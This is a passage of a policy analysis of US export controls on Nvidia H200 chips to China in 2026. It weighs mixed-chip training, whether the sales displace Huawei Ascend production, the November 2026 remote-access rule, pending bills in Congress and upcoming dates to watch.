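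Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to ease the training bottleneck temporarily while still pursuing self-sufficiency. In January, officials had considered protecting domestic chipmakers more directly by requiring H200 buyers to also purchase a set percentage of Chinese chips (The Decoder, *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases*, 2026).

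A company could follow the July guidance and still do more inference on Nvidia chips by training on its new H200s and moving the H800s they replaced to inference. The reported guidance covers the H200s, but nothing suggests that it restricts Nvidia chips already in China. Officials who want to protect the market for domestic inference chips would have to look at all the chips a company has.

### Running one job on different chips

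Companies can avoid many of the problems of using different types of chips by giving each type separate jobs. Combining them in one training run is harder because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Each manufacturer supplies its own communication software, and *HetCCL* (2026) explains that these packages are incompatible, so standard training programs cannot run across a mixed cluster.

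Tang, Li and colleagues (*H2*, 2025) built software to get around this and tested it on a model with 100 billion parameters. They divided the model's layers among up to four types of chip, whose makers they did not name. A chip with plenty of memory could take layers that needed it, while a faster chip with less memory took others. They compared the mixed cluster's speed with the sum of the speeds each type achieved separately.

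| Cluster | Same batch as one chip type alone | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips of three types | 90% | 109% |
| 1,024 chips of four types | 77% | 104% |

The batch is the amount of text the model processes before each update. Results above 100 percent are possible because some chips performed badly on their own. One type, for example, was the fastest at arithmetic but had so little memory that it trained more slowly than two of the others. The lower figures are a safer guide because the larger batches contained three or four times as much text, and enlarging batches eventually wastes computation.

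The chips also gave slightly different numerical results. In a test with a 20-billion-parameter model, the training error on each type of chip differed from the error on an Nvidia A100 by an average of 0.4 to 1.2 percent. Tang and colleagues considered this acceptable, but the test lasted only 300 updates, and a full training run takes many thousands.

*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) reports training models on a mix of the two companies' chips at up to 98 percent of the speed of an all-Nvidia system. But the models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the chips were Chinese. No major Chinese developer appears to have said that it trained a leading model on Nvidia and domestic chips in a single run.

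If the company in the example used all 10,000 H800s and 10,000 well-tuned Ascends for one run, their combined capacity would equal 17,500 H800s. At 77 to 90 percent efficiency, the run would perform like one on about 13,500 to 15,700 H800s. With the Ascends at their original settings, that would fall to 9,700 to 11,200, so adding them could make the run slower than using the H800s alone.

### Whether to count the chips as one pool

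Imported and domestic chips can reasonably be counted together for inference, because users' requests are independent and a company can send each one to whichever chips are free. The count should use measured inference speeds rather than peak arithmetic speed, which would make a 910C equal to five H20s when the tests above suggest about three.

Training compute is harder to add up. A company can run several smaller experiments at once on different chips, and domestic chips could also generate attempts for reinforcement learning while Nvidia chips update the model. For one very large run, the evidence supports counting only the largest group of compatible chips, plus any more of them that other hardware can free by taking over inference. A shipment of H20s or RTX cards can free chips this way, but only while the company still has Nvidia training chips serving users.

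## Whether Nvidia sales slow or speed Huawei's chip production

When a Chinese company buys H200s instead of Ascends that Huawei could have supplied, Huawei loses an order and China gains little computing power. But if Huawei has already sold every Ascend it can make, the H200s add to China's total. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to a shortage of Ascends, so Huawei has probably lost few orders to Nvidia in that time. Nvidia's sales may still affect how much Huawei invests and which software Chinese developers use.

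### The argument that sales hold Huawei back

In July 2025 the Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank, argued that Nvidia's chip sales in China divert money from Huawei. With fewer orders, Huawei would have less revenue for new designs and factories. It would also make fewer chips and so gain less of the experience that usually helps manufacturers reduce defects. Fewer developers would use its software, so faults would take longer to find. All of this would make Huawei's next Ascend chip harder to sell.

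Jensen Huang and David Sacks made this case in Washington. Huang later told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls and was "competing just fine", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American-designed chips would push China to develop its own more effectively. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which US restrictions appear to have encouraged China to replace foreign technology. China would not necessarily stop doing so if the United States lifted the restrictions.

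The argument that Nvidia sales slow Huawei by taking its customers assumes that Huawei is a close rival and can make enough chips to supply those customers itself. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. If Huawei is much further behind, or cannot make enough chips, Nvidia has fewer customers to take from it.

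### The argument that sales add to China's total

Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, an Institute for Progress report, that Huawei's production will remain well short of Chinese demand. American and allied controls limit Huawei's access to chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and it does not lack customers. H200 sales would therefore give China more computing power without reducing the number of Ascend chips Huawei makes. They also expect Beijing to keep supporting Huawei whatever the United States sells.

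Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches the same conclusion. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he calculates that even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026, their combined computing power would be only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total for that year. He estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

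China received far fewer than 3 million H200s in 2026. Smaller shipments are less likely to exceed the shortage, which if anything strengthens the case against displacement.

### What 100,000 H200s would displace

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the same total peak performance as 880,000 H100s. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, so 100,000 H200s are equivalent to about 170,000 Ascends of that year's mix. If buyers treat the two as interchangeable, the number of Ascends displaced is:

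displaced Ascends = imports counted in Ascends − unmet demand

The result cannot be less than zero. The table assumes that Huawei can make 1.5 million chips and counts everything in Ascends.

| Chinese demand | Huawei's sales without imports | Huawei's sales with 100,000 H200s | Ascends displaced | Added to China's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.03 million | 170,000 | 0 |
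| 1.6 million | 1.5 million | 1.43 million | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 0 | 170,000 |

The dispute is mostly about whether demand is closer to 1.2 million or 3 million. At the lower figure, Huawei has spare capacity and loses a sale for every imported chip it could have replaced. If demand is 3 million, Huawei sells everything it can make with or without the H200s.

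Buyers do not treat Nvidia and Huawei chips as interchangeable. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A company that wanted H200s for training might not have bought Ascends instead, even if Huawei had plenty in stock.

Imports could also hurt Huawei by lowering the price of its chips, even if it sold just as many. The price of its 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 percent because of strong demand. If Huawei's expected 2026 revenue of $12 billion included an increase of that size on every chip, losing that increase would cost Huawei $2 billion. But 100,000 H200s would probably not remove the whole increase.

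AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise: the United States would allow exports only of chips that match the performance of widely available Chinese ones. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei without giving Chinese developers a better chip than they could buy at home. During a shortage, though, even these chips would add to China's total supply, so the number sold would still matter.

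### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its production figures, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 chips to about 800,000. The most detailed account from that year, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., SemiAnalysis, 2025), estimates how many processor dies Huawei had, including more than 2.9 million that TSMC had made for it in breach of US export controls. It also estimates how many chips Huawei could complete with the memory available. China had obtained about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

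| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all Chinese AI chips) | – | 200,000 | – | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | – | 300,000–400,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese memory alone | – |
| Epoch AI | – | 800,000 | 1.5 million | – |
| McGuire, median case | – | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
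| McGuire, high case | – | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |

McGuire's figures are assumptions he chose to test his argument, and his high case for 2025 is twice the highest public estimate he had found. He attributes an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 completed chips in 2025 to SemiAnalysis. But in their SemiAnalysis report, Patel and colleagues give almost the same range for 2026 and a figure of 805,000 for 2025. McGuire may have confused the two years or used a different SemiAnalysis report.

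The pessimistic forecast for 2026 assumed that Huawei would run out of foreign memory. Huawei partly avoided this shortage with the 950PR, which appears to use slower memory that is easier to obtain in China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs using stockpiled and smuggled memory, and 320,000 of the faster 950DTs. Huawei expected to ship the same total, according to the Wall Street Journal. Both figures are forecasts, and Huawei planned to release the 950DT only at the end of the year.

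Huawei's revenue suggests that the higher estimates for 2025 may be too high. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors that year, according to *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* in Tom's Hardware. Khan and colleagues' comparison of the H200 and the 910C implies that a 910C costs about 88 percent as much as an H200, or about $24,000 if an H200 costs $27,000. At that price, Huawei would have earned $7.5 billion by selling only about 315,000 chips.

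Huawei may have sold many cheaper 910Bs, given large customers discounts or put chips in its own data centres without recording a sale. This could explain some of the gap, but the estimate of 805,000 chips would still require an average price of only about $9,300. For 2026, $12 billion in revenue and 1.5 million chips imply about $8,000 each. That is easier to believe because half of the chips use cheaper memory and the revenue forecast covered only orders already placed.

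### Orders Huawei cannot fill

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed many of the orders behind the $12 billion forecast. Tom's Hardware reported that even the full 950PR target of 750,000 chips would probably not satisfy demand. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by late August, while companies still did not have enough H200s. Huawei executive Eric Xu said in September that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China but that Huawei could not meet even Chinese demand (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026).

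DeepSeek's founder reportedly wanted 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators and received 16,000. Chinese customers also ordered more than 6 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards. Some of those orders were probably inflated, and Huawei has reason to advertise that its products are popular. But so many companies probably wouldn't accept long waits for workstation cards if they could easily get more Ascends.

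Even when Huawei's Ascend chips are in short supply, Chinese companies with less familiar chips and software may have more trouble finding buyers, and Nvidia's sales could hurt them first. But the sector is growing quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that revenue at Cambricon, one of the larger Chinese designers, grew by about 4,300 percent in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, from a very small base. 3DTested reports that J.P. Morgan analysts expected Cambricon to obtain 300,000 to 350,000 large chips in 2026 from SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, up from 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025.

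### What the H20 ban showed

The H20 ban of April 2025 is the best natural experiment on this question because it abruptly removed Nvidia's main product from the Chinese market. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that Huawei's AI chip sales in China grew from a third of Nvidia's in 2024 to about the same amount in 2025. According to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, each had about 40 percent of a $20.4 billion market in 2025.

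Huawei's market share would have risen even if the ban had brought it no new orders, because the ban cut Nvidia's sales. Nvidia estimated that it lost about $10.5 billion in H20 sales by late July. If Nvidia had made those sales and Huawei had still earned its $8.2 billion, Huawei's share would have been only about 26 percent. Market share alone therefore can't show whether Huawei sold more chips because of the ban.

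Ascend production rose by about 300,000 chips from 2024 to 2025, according to Patel and colleagues' figures. Nvidia lost sales of about 700,000 to 875,000 H20s, and judging by how fast each chip generates text, 260,000 to 320,000 910Cs could do the same work. This close match is probably a coincidence, because most of the memory for Huawei's 2025 chips came from stockpiles built before the ban. Samsung alone shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December 2024, between the announcement of the US memory controls and the date they took full effect.

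Patel and colleagues concluded that a memory shortage kept Huawei from making more chips in 2025. This is the strongest evidence that China's loss of the H20 did not cause the increase in Huawei's production, since extra customers could not have supplied the missing memory.

Other events make the experiment less clean:

- DeepSeek's R1 model had increased demand for AI chips in January 2025.
- Chinese companies already had 1.1 to 1.6 million H20s, which softened the effect of the ban.
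- Beijing began discouraging H20 purchases in August, soon after Washington agreed to allow them again.

Cambricon's growth is also weak evidence of the ban's effect, because its revenue had grown at about the same rate in the first quarter of 2025, before the licence requirement. Fear of future restrictions and Beijing's support for domestic suppliers may both have contributed.

### Market shares in 2026

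Estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 differ widely. Huang has said it fell to effectively nothing, but IDC, a market research firm, ranked Nvidia first by accelerators shipped in the first half of the year, according to HeadTopics' *화웨이 딥시크 주도로 중국, 엔비디아 대체 기술 개발 가속화*, a Korean news summary.

| Supplier | 2025, share of revenue (Bernstein) | First half of 2026, share of chips (IDC) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 40% | 34% |
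| Huawei | 40% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 3% | 7% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |

The two columns are not directly comparable because IDC counts a cheap card the same as an expensive accelerator. Licensed Hopper sales make up very little of Nvidia's 34 percent. If Huawei shipped about 500,000 Ascends in those six months, Nvidia would have shipped about 600,000 chips based on IDC's shares, but its licensed sales in the quarter to July were enough for fewer than 33,000 H200s. The rest may be weaker cards, older stock and chips that reached China through unofficial routes.

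Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have 55 to 60 percent of the Chinese market in 2026 without H200 sales and 45 to 48 percent with them. Nvidia would have 8 percent without the sales and 30 to 35 percent with them. If the market stays the same size, the midpoints of these ranges imply that Huawei would lose about 45 cents for every extra dollar Nvidia earned.

But H200 sales should expand the market if companies cannot buy enough chips. If the market grew 24 percent as a result, Huawei could earn as much as before with its smaller share. Bernstein's forecast is therefore consistent with H200s replacing many of Huawei's sales or none of them.

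### What the H200 halt can show

Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to stop shipping licensed Hopper chips is a much weaker test. Only about 30,000 to 50,000 H200s had reportedly reached the mainland with Beijing's approval. Those chips are equivalent to at most 85,000 Ascends, or about 6 percent of Huawei's expected output for the year, so the effect would be small even in a perfect experiment.

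The effect of Nvidia sales on Huawei's production is harder to isolate because on 16 November the US government restricted foreign data centres from renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Analysts estimate that such centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A jump in Ascend orders in early 2027 could easily be a response to that rule.

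The reactions so far are consistent with a shortage of suitable domestic chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres, and Tencent's president warned that the company's next model could take longer to develop. If suitable domestic chips were plentiful, both companies could have moved more of their work to them. If Huawei is already producing all it can, the loss of Nvidia's chips should raise Ascend prices and waiting times before it increases Ascend production.

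### Keeping China dependent on American technology

Nvidia's sales could hold back Huawei's software even if they don't slow its chip production. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* describes the argument that selling chips keeps Chinese developers using CUDA and gives the United States influence over the technology they build on. Engineers with H200s can keep improving CUDA programs, while those with only Ascend chips must find and fix the problems in Huawei's software.

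Khan and colleagues consider a version of this argument. If American chips are available, Beijing might send scarce Ascend chips to state-backed users, who are less able to improve the software than DeepSeek's engineers. A complete ban could encourage officials to give more Ascends to DeepSeek instead. Khan and colleagues think this is plausible but point out that better software is of little use to Huawei if it cannot make enough chips.

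Critics also doubt that a chip creates lasting dependence. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, contrasts chips with electricity, whose supply the seller can keep controlling. Once a Chinese company has an H200, it can run Chinese software on it and gradually add domestic chips. Moving away from Nvidia is expensive for a company with CUDA programs, but a large company can spread that cost over many chips and several years.

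Before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it gave Huawei early access to adapt the model to Ascend chips but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same opportunity, Tom's Hardware reports. The release also encouraged cloud companies to order more Ascends. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*. H200 sales might slightly slow the shift to domestic chips, but the leading companies now have reasons to support those chips whether or not they can buy Nvidia's.

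### Why Beijing protects Huawei's market

The Chinese government can guarantee customers for Huawei even when American chips are available. Its regulators have told new data-centre projects that received any state money to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Officials were also reportedly considering allowing fewer than 200,000 H200 imports. Even if all of them replaced Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei would lose demand for about 340,000 chips, less than a quarter of its expected 2026 output.

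Beijing's restrictions on imports to protect Huawei seem odd if Huawei cannot meet demand. McGuire thought in December 2025 that Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. This looked reasonable at the time, but Beijing kept restricting the H200 after Washington approved it. Gordon (2025) suggested that domestic chips might now be considered as good as those Nvidia could sell, which is a more plausible explanation for the H20 than for the H200.

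Officials may be thinking about the factories China is building. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years, and a company is more willing to pay for new equipment if it expects buyers when the factory opens. The argument about demand is most persuasive here, because orders expected in 2028 can affect investment in 2026 even if Huawei has no chips left to sell today.

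But this investment was already growing in 2024, when Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence. Huawei spent about $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, 27 percent more than in 2023, according to Patel and colleagues. Chinese companies bought about a million H20s that year. Competition from the H20 did not stop Huawei from investing, though Huawei might have invested even more without that competition.

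Beijing's desire for self-sufficiency also predates the AI chip controls, which began in 2022. The Washington Examiner notes that President Xi Jinping called for domestic substitutes for foreign technology in 2020. But Washington had begun cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, so US policy may already have influenced him. The new offer of H200s is unlikely to restore Beijing's trust in American supply, especially after the sudden H20 ban.

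Displacement could matter more as Chinese memory production grows. In McGuire's high case, Ascend output increases fivefold between 2025 and 2027. Bernstein expects spending on AI chips in China to grow a little more than fourfold between 2025 and 2028. If both are right, Huawei might begin to have spare chips in 2027, and imported H200s could then take orders from it. Beijing could respond by admitting fewer H200s, as it did when Huawei had no chips to spare.

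## What could end or extend the loosened policy by 2030

Chinese officials can refuse H200 imports at any time, and American officials could withdraw permission to sell the chips almost as quickly, because the policy consists of a Commerce Department rule that a later rule can replace and licences that officials can suspend. As of 1 December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring or forbidding the sales.

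The policy can also survive without any chips reaching China. In late November 2026 the rule was still in force, but Nvidia had stopped shipping. Conversely, the government could stop approving new applications while Chinese companies went on importing H200s under licences already granted.

### What officials can undo without Congress

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its license review policy for chips such as the H200, and it could restore the presumption of denial by revising the policy again. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from most court review and from the usual duty to consult the public before issuing a rule. The January rule took effect the day BIS published it, and a reversal could do the same.

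Officials may not need a rule to stop H200 sales. They stopped H20 sales in 2025 with a notice to Nvidia, and they could leave H200 applications undecided.

Existing licences could outlast a change in the review policy. BIS licences normally last four years, so one granted in May 2026 could run until spring 2030 unless BIS set a shorter term. But the export regulations let BIS change, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. A president who wanted to end the sales completely would have to revoke existing licences as well as refuse new ones.

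BIS could also suspend only some of the licences. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that more than 30 percent of the chips approved by May 2026 were for companies that the Defense Department has put on its list of Chinese military companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The list does not ban exports, and Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not formally on it when BIS approved their licences. Still, these licences would probably be the easiest to withdraw, because officials could present the decision as a correction and leave the rest of the policy alone.

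BIS could loosen the policy just as easily, by raising the ceilings on TPP and memory bandwidth. A company planning a data centre for 2029 therefore can't be sure that the H200 will still be available or still be the best Nvidia chip on offer.

### The split inside the administration

When it released a rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, BIS (2026) told the press that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally takes responsibility for its own rules, and the Treasury is not one of the four departments that normally review chip licences. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce under secretary, called the disclaimer unprecedented and thought it might indicate a breakdown in coordination, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*.

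The departments had also been arguing about Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had for months supported adding the company to the Entity List. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the decision to avoid escalating tensions with China. The Commerce Department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

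The Commerce Department has been the main supporter of H200 sales inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. If Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Kessler lost influence, approvals could slow even if the rule stayed the same.

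However, the officials who overruled them on remote access may not want to end the H200 policy. Bessent defended the H20 deal in 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio opposed selling Blackwell chips, and his department wanted stricter H200 licences, which could still allow sales.

Trump's view matters most. He announced the H200 decision himself, and at his November summit with Xi Jinping he still seemed keen to distinguish the most sophisticated chips from the older ones American companies could sell, according to a syndicated report on NDTV. BIS is unlikely to restore the presumption of denial while he thinks this way. But he promised H20 licences only three months after his administration had blocked the chip, so his support may not last.

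### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts American chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 H200s or 214 B300s would reach the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence, and those that later take on enough Chinese customers need one too. BIS also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent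 in the United States. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content.

None of this changed the H200 policy. National Law Review (2026) lists no change to the January review policy among the rule's provisions. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, published a week after the rule took effect, still describes H200 sales as licensed case by case. The rule's wording seems broad enough to cover a large H200 data centre inside China as well as one abroad. But BIS reviews those applications case by case too, so the main effect there would be more paperwork.

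The rule makes chips inside China more valuable. Chinese companies could previously rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes, and had little other legal access to them. BIS rejected applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put more than 1.1 million accelerators in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen*. A company that could rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia had only a modest need for H200s at home. If it can no longer rent them, its alternative to the H200 may be an Ascend chip, which is harder to train on and hard to obtain.

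If Chinese companies lost all the AI computing power they rent abroad, an estimated 30 percent of their total, they would need about 43 percent more at home to replace it. The real loss will probably be smaller, since some data centres will get licences and others will stay below the threshold.

Jefferies, an investment bank, forecast that the rule might reduce Nvidia's 2027 data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. By comparison, licensed Hopper sales to China would bring in $9.6 billion a year if every quarter matched Nvidia's best one. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. Both predictions could be right if Nvidia lost the Southeast Asian orders and sold the chips elsewhere.

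This could help either extend or end the H200 policy. Chinese companies now have a stronger case for asking Beijing to let in more H200s. In Washington, opponents of the sales can argue that it makes little sense to stop a company from renting chips in Malaysia and then sell it chips for a data centre in China. Supporters can answer that selling an older chip is an acceptable risk now that the United States has restricted access to better ones.

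The rule may be vulnerable in court. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power to a customer was not an export, since nothing was shipped or transmitted. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether current law allows everything in the rule. If a court overturned the rule, the H200 policy would remain, but Chinese companies could again rent better chips abroad and would have less reason to buy H200s.

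### The bills in Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to him was a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after Trump intervened. Lau and colleagues report that the episode strengthened a bipartisan push to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

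Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach measures that might not pass alone. By mid-October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved its own version of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress expected to pass the final bill in December. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both supported including chip restrictions in it.

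| Bill | Main provision | Status on 1 December 2026 | Likely effect on H200 sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | A permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them | Revised text proposed for the defence bill | Depends on which chips the ban covers |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on advanced chips and reports of diversion | Revised text proposed for the defence bill | No ban, but Beijing might object |
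| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on the remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not yet law | None directly |
| GAIN AI Act | First refusal for American buyers before chips go to China | Left out of the 2026 defence bill | Could delay sales when chips are scarce |

The AI Overwatch Act is the most direct threat to the H200 policy. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, originally proposed giving Congress the power to block chip exports to China. That power might have had little effect, because a president can generally veto any measure Congress passes to overrule him. A ban written into law would not require a new vote in Congress on each sale.

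The ban's effect will depend on how it defines "most advanced" chips. If Congress set the limit just below Blackwell, the law would preserve the government's existing restrictions and still allow H200 sales. It would also prevent Trump from allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, as he has suggested he could. A limit at the 2023 threshold of 4,800 TPP would end H200 sales. *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), from the tabloid Radar Online, reports that the Senate's defence bill included a version of the ban by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Lawmakers were still circulating revised text in November, so the final wording was not settled.

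The Chip Security Act is mainly a measure against smuggling. Nvidia offers customers its own optional software that can show which country a chip is in, but opposes a legal requirement. For a licensed H200, the software would normally confirm that the chip was in China, where it was supposed to be. But China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over this kind of tracking. If Congress made tracking compulsory, Beijing would have another reason to refuse H200s that Washington still allowed.

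The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a clearer legal basis for its November rule. The House has passed the bill, introduced by Republican Michael Lawler, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If the bill becomes law, the rule will be harder to challenge, and the demand it creates for chips inside China will probably last longer.

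GAIN AI seems to have lost momentum. Lau and colleagues do not list it among the four bills whose text lawmakers were circulating in November. BIS had already adopted part of the idea in January 2026 by requiring Nvidia to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. GAIN AI would protect American customers more strongly, because they could claim the chips themselves instead of relying on Nvidia's certification.

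### What the Democratic victories change

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

The new Democratic majority cannot end the H200 policy by itself. Senate rules normally require 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If every member voted, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

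Republican support is possible, at least for some restrictions. Mast wrote the AI Overwatch Act, and Michael McCaul, a former chairman of Mast's committee, said the sales meant the United States was "arming China". Voting to override Trump is harder for a Republican than criticising his policy, but many did so after he vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode that veto nine days later. A chip ban would therefore be safer from a veto in the defence bill than as a separate bill.

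Democrats can investigate through their committees without any Republican votes. In November Mast released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential, and his successor could demand newer ones. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised to investigate both the administration and Nvidia's leadership. House Democrats have already opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions, though an inquiry is not evidence that they did. Officials who expect to defend each licence at a hearing may approve fewer.

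### The trade truce and the summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their earlier meetings extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and produced a framework for lowering tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but settled little on chips.

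China's strongest leverage is its control of minerals that American manufacturers need. It suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November. Beijing could also tighten its controls on rare earths again. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the remote-access rule but did not specify them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, advised Beijing not to use rare earths as leverage, because that would destroy the truce. She also said Trump was Xi's "best option" for preventing further chip controls.

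The truce probably helps preserve the H200 policy. Banning a chip that Trump personally approved would be a visible escalation, and his officials described the H20's return in 2025 as part of a trade deal.

But the truce does not prevent every new restriction, since BIS released the remote-access rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, doubted that summits would change Washington's basic decision to compete with China. A threat to withdraw the H200 would also have little force while Beijing was admitting so few of the chips. Beijing probably cares more about regaining access to Blackwell chips abroad, so Washington can bargain over that access instead and may leave the H200 policy unchanged.

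If the truce collapsed, Trump could suspend H200 licences within days. China could respond by restricting minerals, and Trump might restore the licences as part of the next deal, much as he did with the H20. Chinese companies might therefore go through several periods without the chips even if the policy survived until 2030.

### Permission without shipments

Nvidia may not use its licences even if US officials want the sales to continue. Licensed Hopper sales to China were only about 2.2 percent of its data-centre revenue in their best quarter. Sales of its newer chips do not lead to hearings about the Chinese military, and Nvidia already has more orders for those chips than it can fill.

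Nvidia is also under pressure to show that it complies with export controls. When the board reinstated Huang, Trump urged the company to continue its internal investigation of its compliance (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. Resuming H200 shipments before the investigation ends would be awkward, but Huang has long wanted to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's technology and may accept the risk.

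Shipments to the mainland require a valid American licence, Nvidia's willingness to sell and Beijing's permission to import. Losing any one of these stops the chips, but only the loss of the licences would mean that the United States had ended the policy. A quarter with no sales is therefore weak evidence about American policy, and chips may not arrive even after the United States issues new licences.

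### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 December 2026 | Huang and Nvidia's chief lawyer, Tim Teter, are due to testify, and a Senate committee holds a hearing | Any plan to resume shipments |
| December 2026 | Congress finishes the defence bill | Whether its chip ban covers the H200 |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi attend the G20 summit in Miami | A longer truce or a deal on chips |
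| 3 January 2027 | The new Congress meets | Subpoenas and new bills |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires | New limits on chips or rare earths |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the remote-access rule | Changes to the 12 million TPP threshold |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90-day deadline for existing data centres ends | How many get licences to keep their Chinese customers |
| 7 November 2028 | Presidential election | The candidates' positions on chip sales |
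| 20 January 2029 | The next president takes office | A new BIS rule or suspended licences |
| Spring 2030 | Four-year licences issued in spring 2026 expire | Whether BIS renews them |

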